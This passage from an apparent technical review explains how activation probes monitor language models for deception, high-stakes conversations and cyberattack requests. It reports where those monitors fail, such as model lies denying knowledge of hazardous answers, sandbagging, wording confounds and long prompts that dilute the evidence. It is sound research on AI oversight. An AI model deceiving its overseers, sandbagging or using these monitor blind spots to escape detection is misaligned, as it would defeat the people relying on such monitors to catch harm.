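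### Deception

The best-known method for training deception probes comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The training data are simple factual statements, presented as the model's reply to an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. A logistic probe learns to predict from the activations which instruction the model was given. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on much more elaborate deception, such as sandbagging and concealing insider trading, and obtained AUROCs above 0.96. However, the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and later work found that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play.

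Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. AUROC averaged 0.689, ranging from 0.984 for a game where the model must convince the user of something false to 0.374 for lies about known facts under pressure. Probes trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe can therefore separate lies from honest replies within almost every dataset, but the standard training pairs often yield the wrong direction. The probes trained on the test datasets may also have used confounds specific to each one.

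Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, evaluated detectors at fixed thresholds as well as by ranking. They used Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies by four language models. At the benchmark's threshold, where a probe flags 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions, probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions were near chance on most of the datasets. The strongest detector overall was a language model that reads the transcript.

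The text-reading model fails on one dataset, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it knows. The transcript of such a lie can be identical to that of an honest reply. The benchmark's probe on layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B also did poorly on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.12, although probes could have an advantage here. A probe trained the same way on the middle layer ranked the lies well but caught none of them at the 1 percent threshold.

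More flexible probes don't solve this problem. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several kinds of probe on other deception data and tested them on Mistral-Small-24B. On the same type of denial, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.14 and one with quadratic terms had 0.16. A linear probe trained on half of the dataset reached 0.94 on the other half, but it had the advantage of using activations from after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

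Wording explains some of the apparent successes. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, so flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues had derived several directions from role-play by honest and deceptive characters. To control for wording, they compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." On these replies, the three main directions did no better than random ones.

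They also built a direction for knowledge by contrasting questions that the model can answer with questions that nobody can answer, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two of the four models, and narrowly in a third. It worked better because its training data varied whether the model could answer the question, which determines whether such a denial is a lie. But it is useful only for lies about knowledge. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1 percent of each dataset's honest replies, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47 percent of the lies in any model.

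### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's actions or answers could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples. It also labelled the six test sets, which contained different material, including medical notes, mental-health messages and requests to use software tools. The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. The best type of probe weighted each token by learned importance, although simple averaging did almost as well.

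The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on the test sets, similar to that of medium-sized language models that read the text, and used about a millionth of the compute. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe detected 43 percent of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55 percent for the best language model.

Half of the test examples were high-stakes, but such cases would be much rarer in many applications. If they made up 100 of 100,000 conversations, the probe would flag 43 of them and about 1,000 of the others, so only 4 percent of its alarms would be correct. For the best text-reading model, the figure would be 5 percent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is suitable as the sole monitor when a false alarm directly affects a user. They recommend using probes to select conversations for closer inspection.

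Wording misled these probes too. One probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the scores may partly measure how closely the probes match its labels, though people who checked those labels largely agreed with them.

### Cyberattack requests and pooling over tokens

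Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, some harmful and some harmless. The long test prompts contained whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, with two linear probes and the probe they selected for further work.

| Error | Linear, average over tokens | Linear, highest moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
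|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
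| Missed long attacks | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack because averaging dilutes the evidence, as it does with the small lesions in X-rays. A 90-token harmful request is only a ten-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt.

Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but creates false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1 percent for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59 percent for one of 900,000 tokens. The second linear probe in the table reduces the problem by averaging over neighbouring tokens before it takes the maximum, but it still flagged 13.6 percent of ordinary long prompts.

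The selected probe first passes each token's activations through a small neural network. It then computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. This probe is not linear, so its improvement over the linear probes comes from both the pooling and the added flexibility. The pooling matters a great deal, since a nonlinear probe with a weighted average over the whole prompt still missed 88 percent of long attacks.

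When Kramár and colleagues trained that probe on long prompts as well, it missed only 1.3 percent of long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much. They also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending Gemini only the prompts with uncertain probe scores, about 8 percent of the total. The combination had a lower overall error than either detector alone, though this result had a large uncertainty.

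### Training data, thresholds and new model versions

Choosing training data that resemble the intended use often helps more than changing the probe. Natarajan and colleagues found that, across 2,000 deception probes, the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 71 percent of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 3 percent. The best single pair of instructions raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the pairs using the test results.

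McKenzie and colleagues improved their high-stakes probes significantly by adding 32 real, labelled examples from the same source as the test data to their synthetic training data. With more such examples, the probes surpassed their best prompted language model in AUROC. Keeping the synthetic data still helped when 256 real examples were available.

Setting the threshold also requires realistic data, because scores can shift between datasets even when the probe still ranks examples well. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90 percent of harmful XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19 to 34 percent of harmful OR-Bench prompts. At the default threshold, they caught 59 to 81 percent of those harmful prompts but also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded alarming. They flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions, so a test on those alone would have missed the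 high false-positive rate.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using validation data that included samples of real user traffic. They gave a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Someone who weighted these errors differently would choose another threshold for the same probe.

A probe trained on one version of a network can still work on a later version. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe's output doesn't change when representations move perpendicular to its weight vector, which may explain why the rotation had little effect on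 the AUROC.

Refitting on the successor still raised the AUROC by 0.006 to 0.033 over the transferred probe. Leask and Al Moubayed found that when a base model's probe transfers poorly to a fine-tuned version, a simple transformation of the activations is sometimes part of the cause. Refitting the same type of probe can correct for this.

A probe's old threshold may fail after a model update even when its direction still works. Tsatsos's transferred probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of the harmless but alarming prompts on the models trained on written reasoning, compared with 29 to 42 percent on the base models. Testing the probe on labelled prompts after each update would reveal such a change, but measuring the rotation would not, because the angle didn't predict how well a probe transferred.
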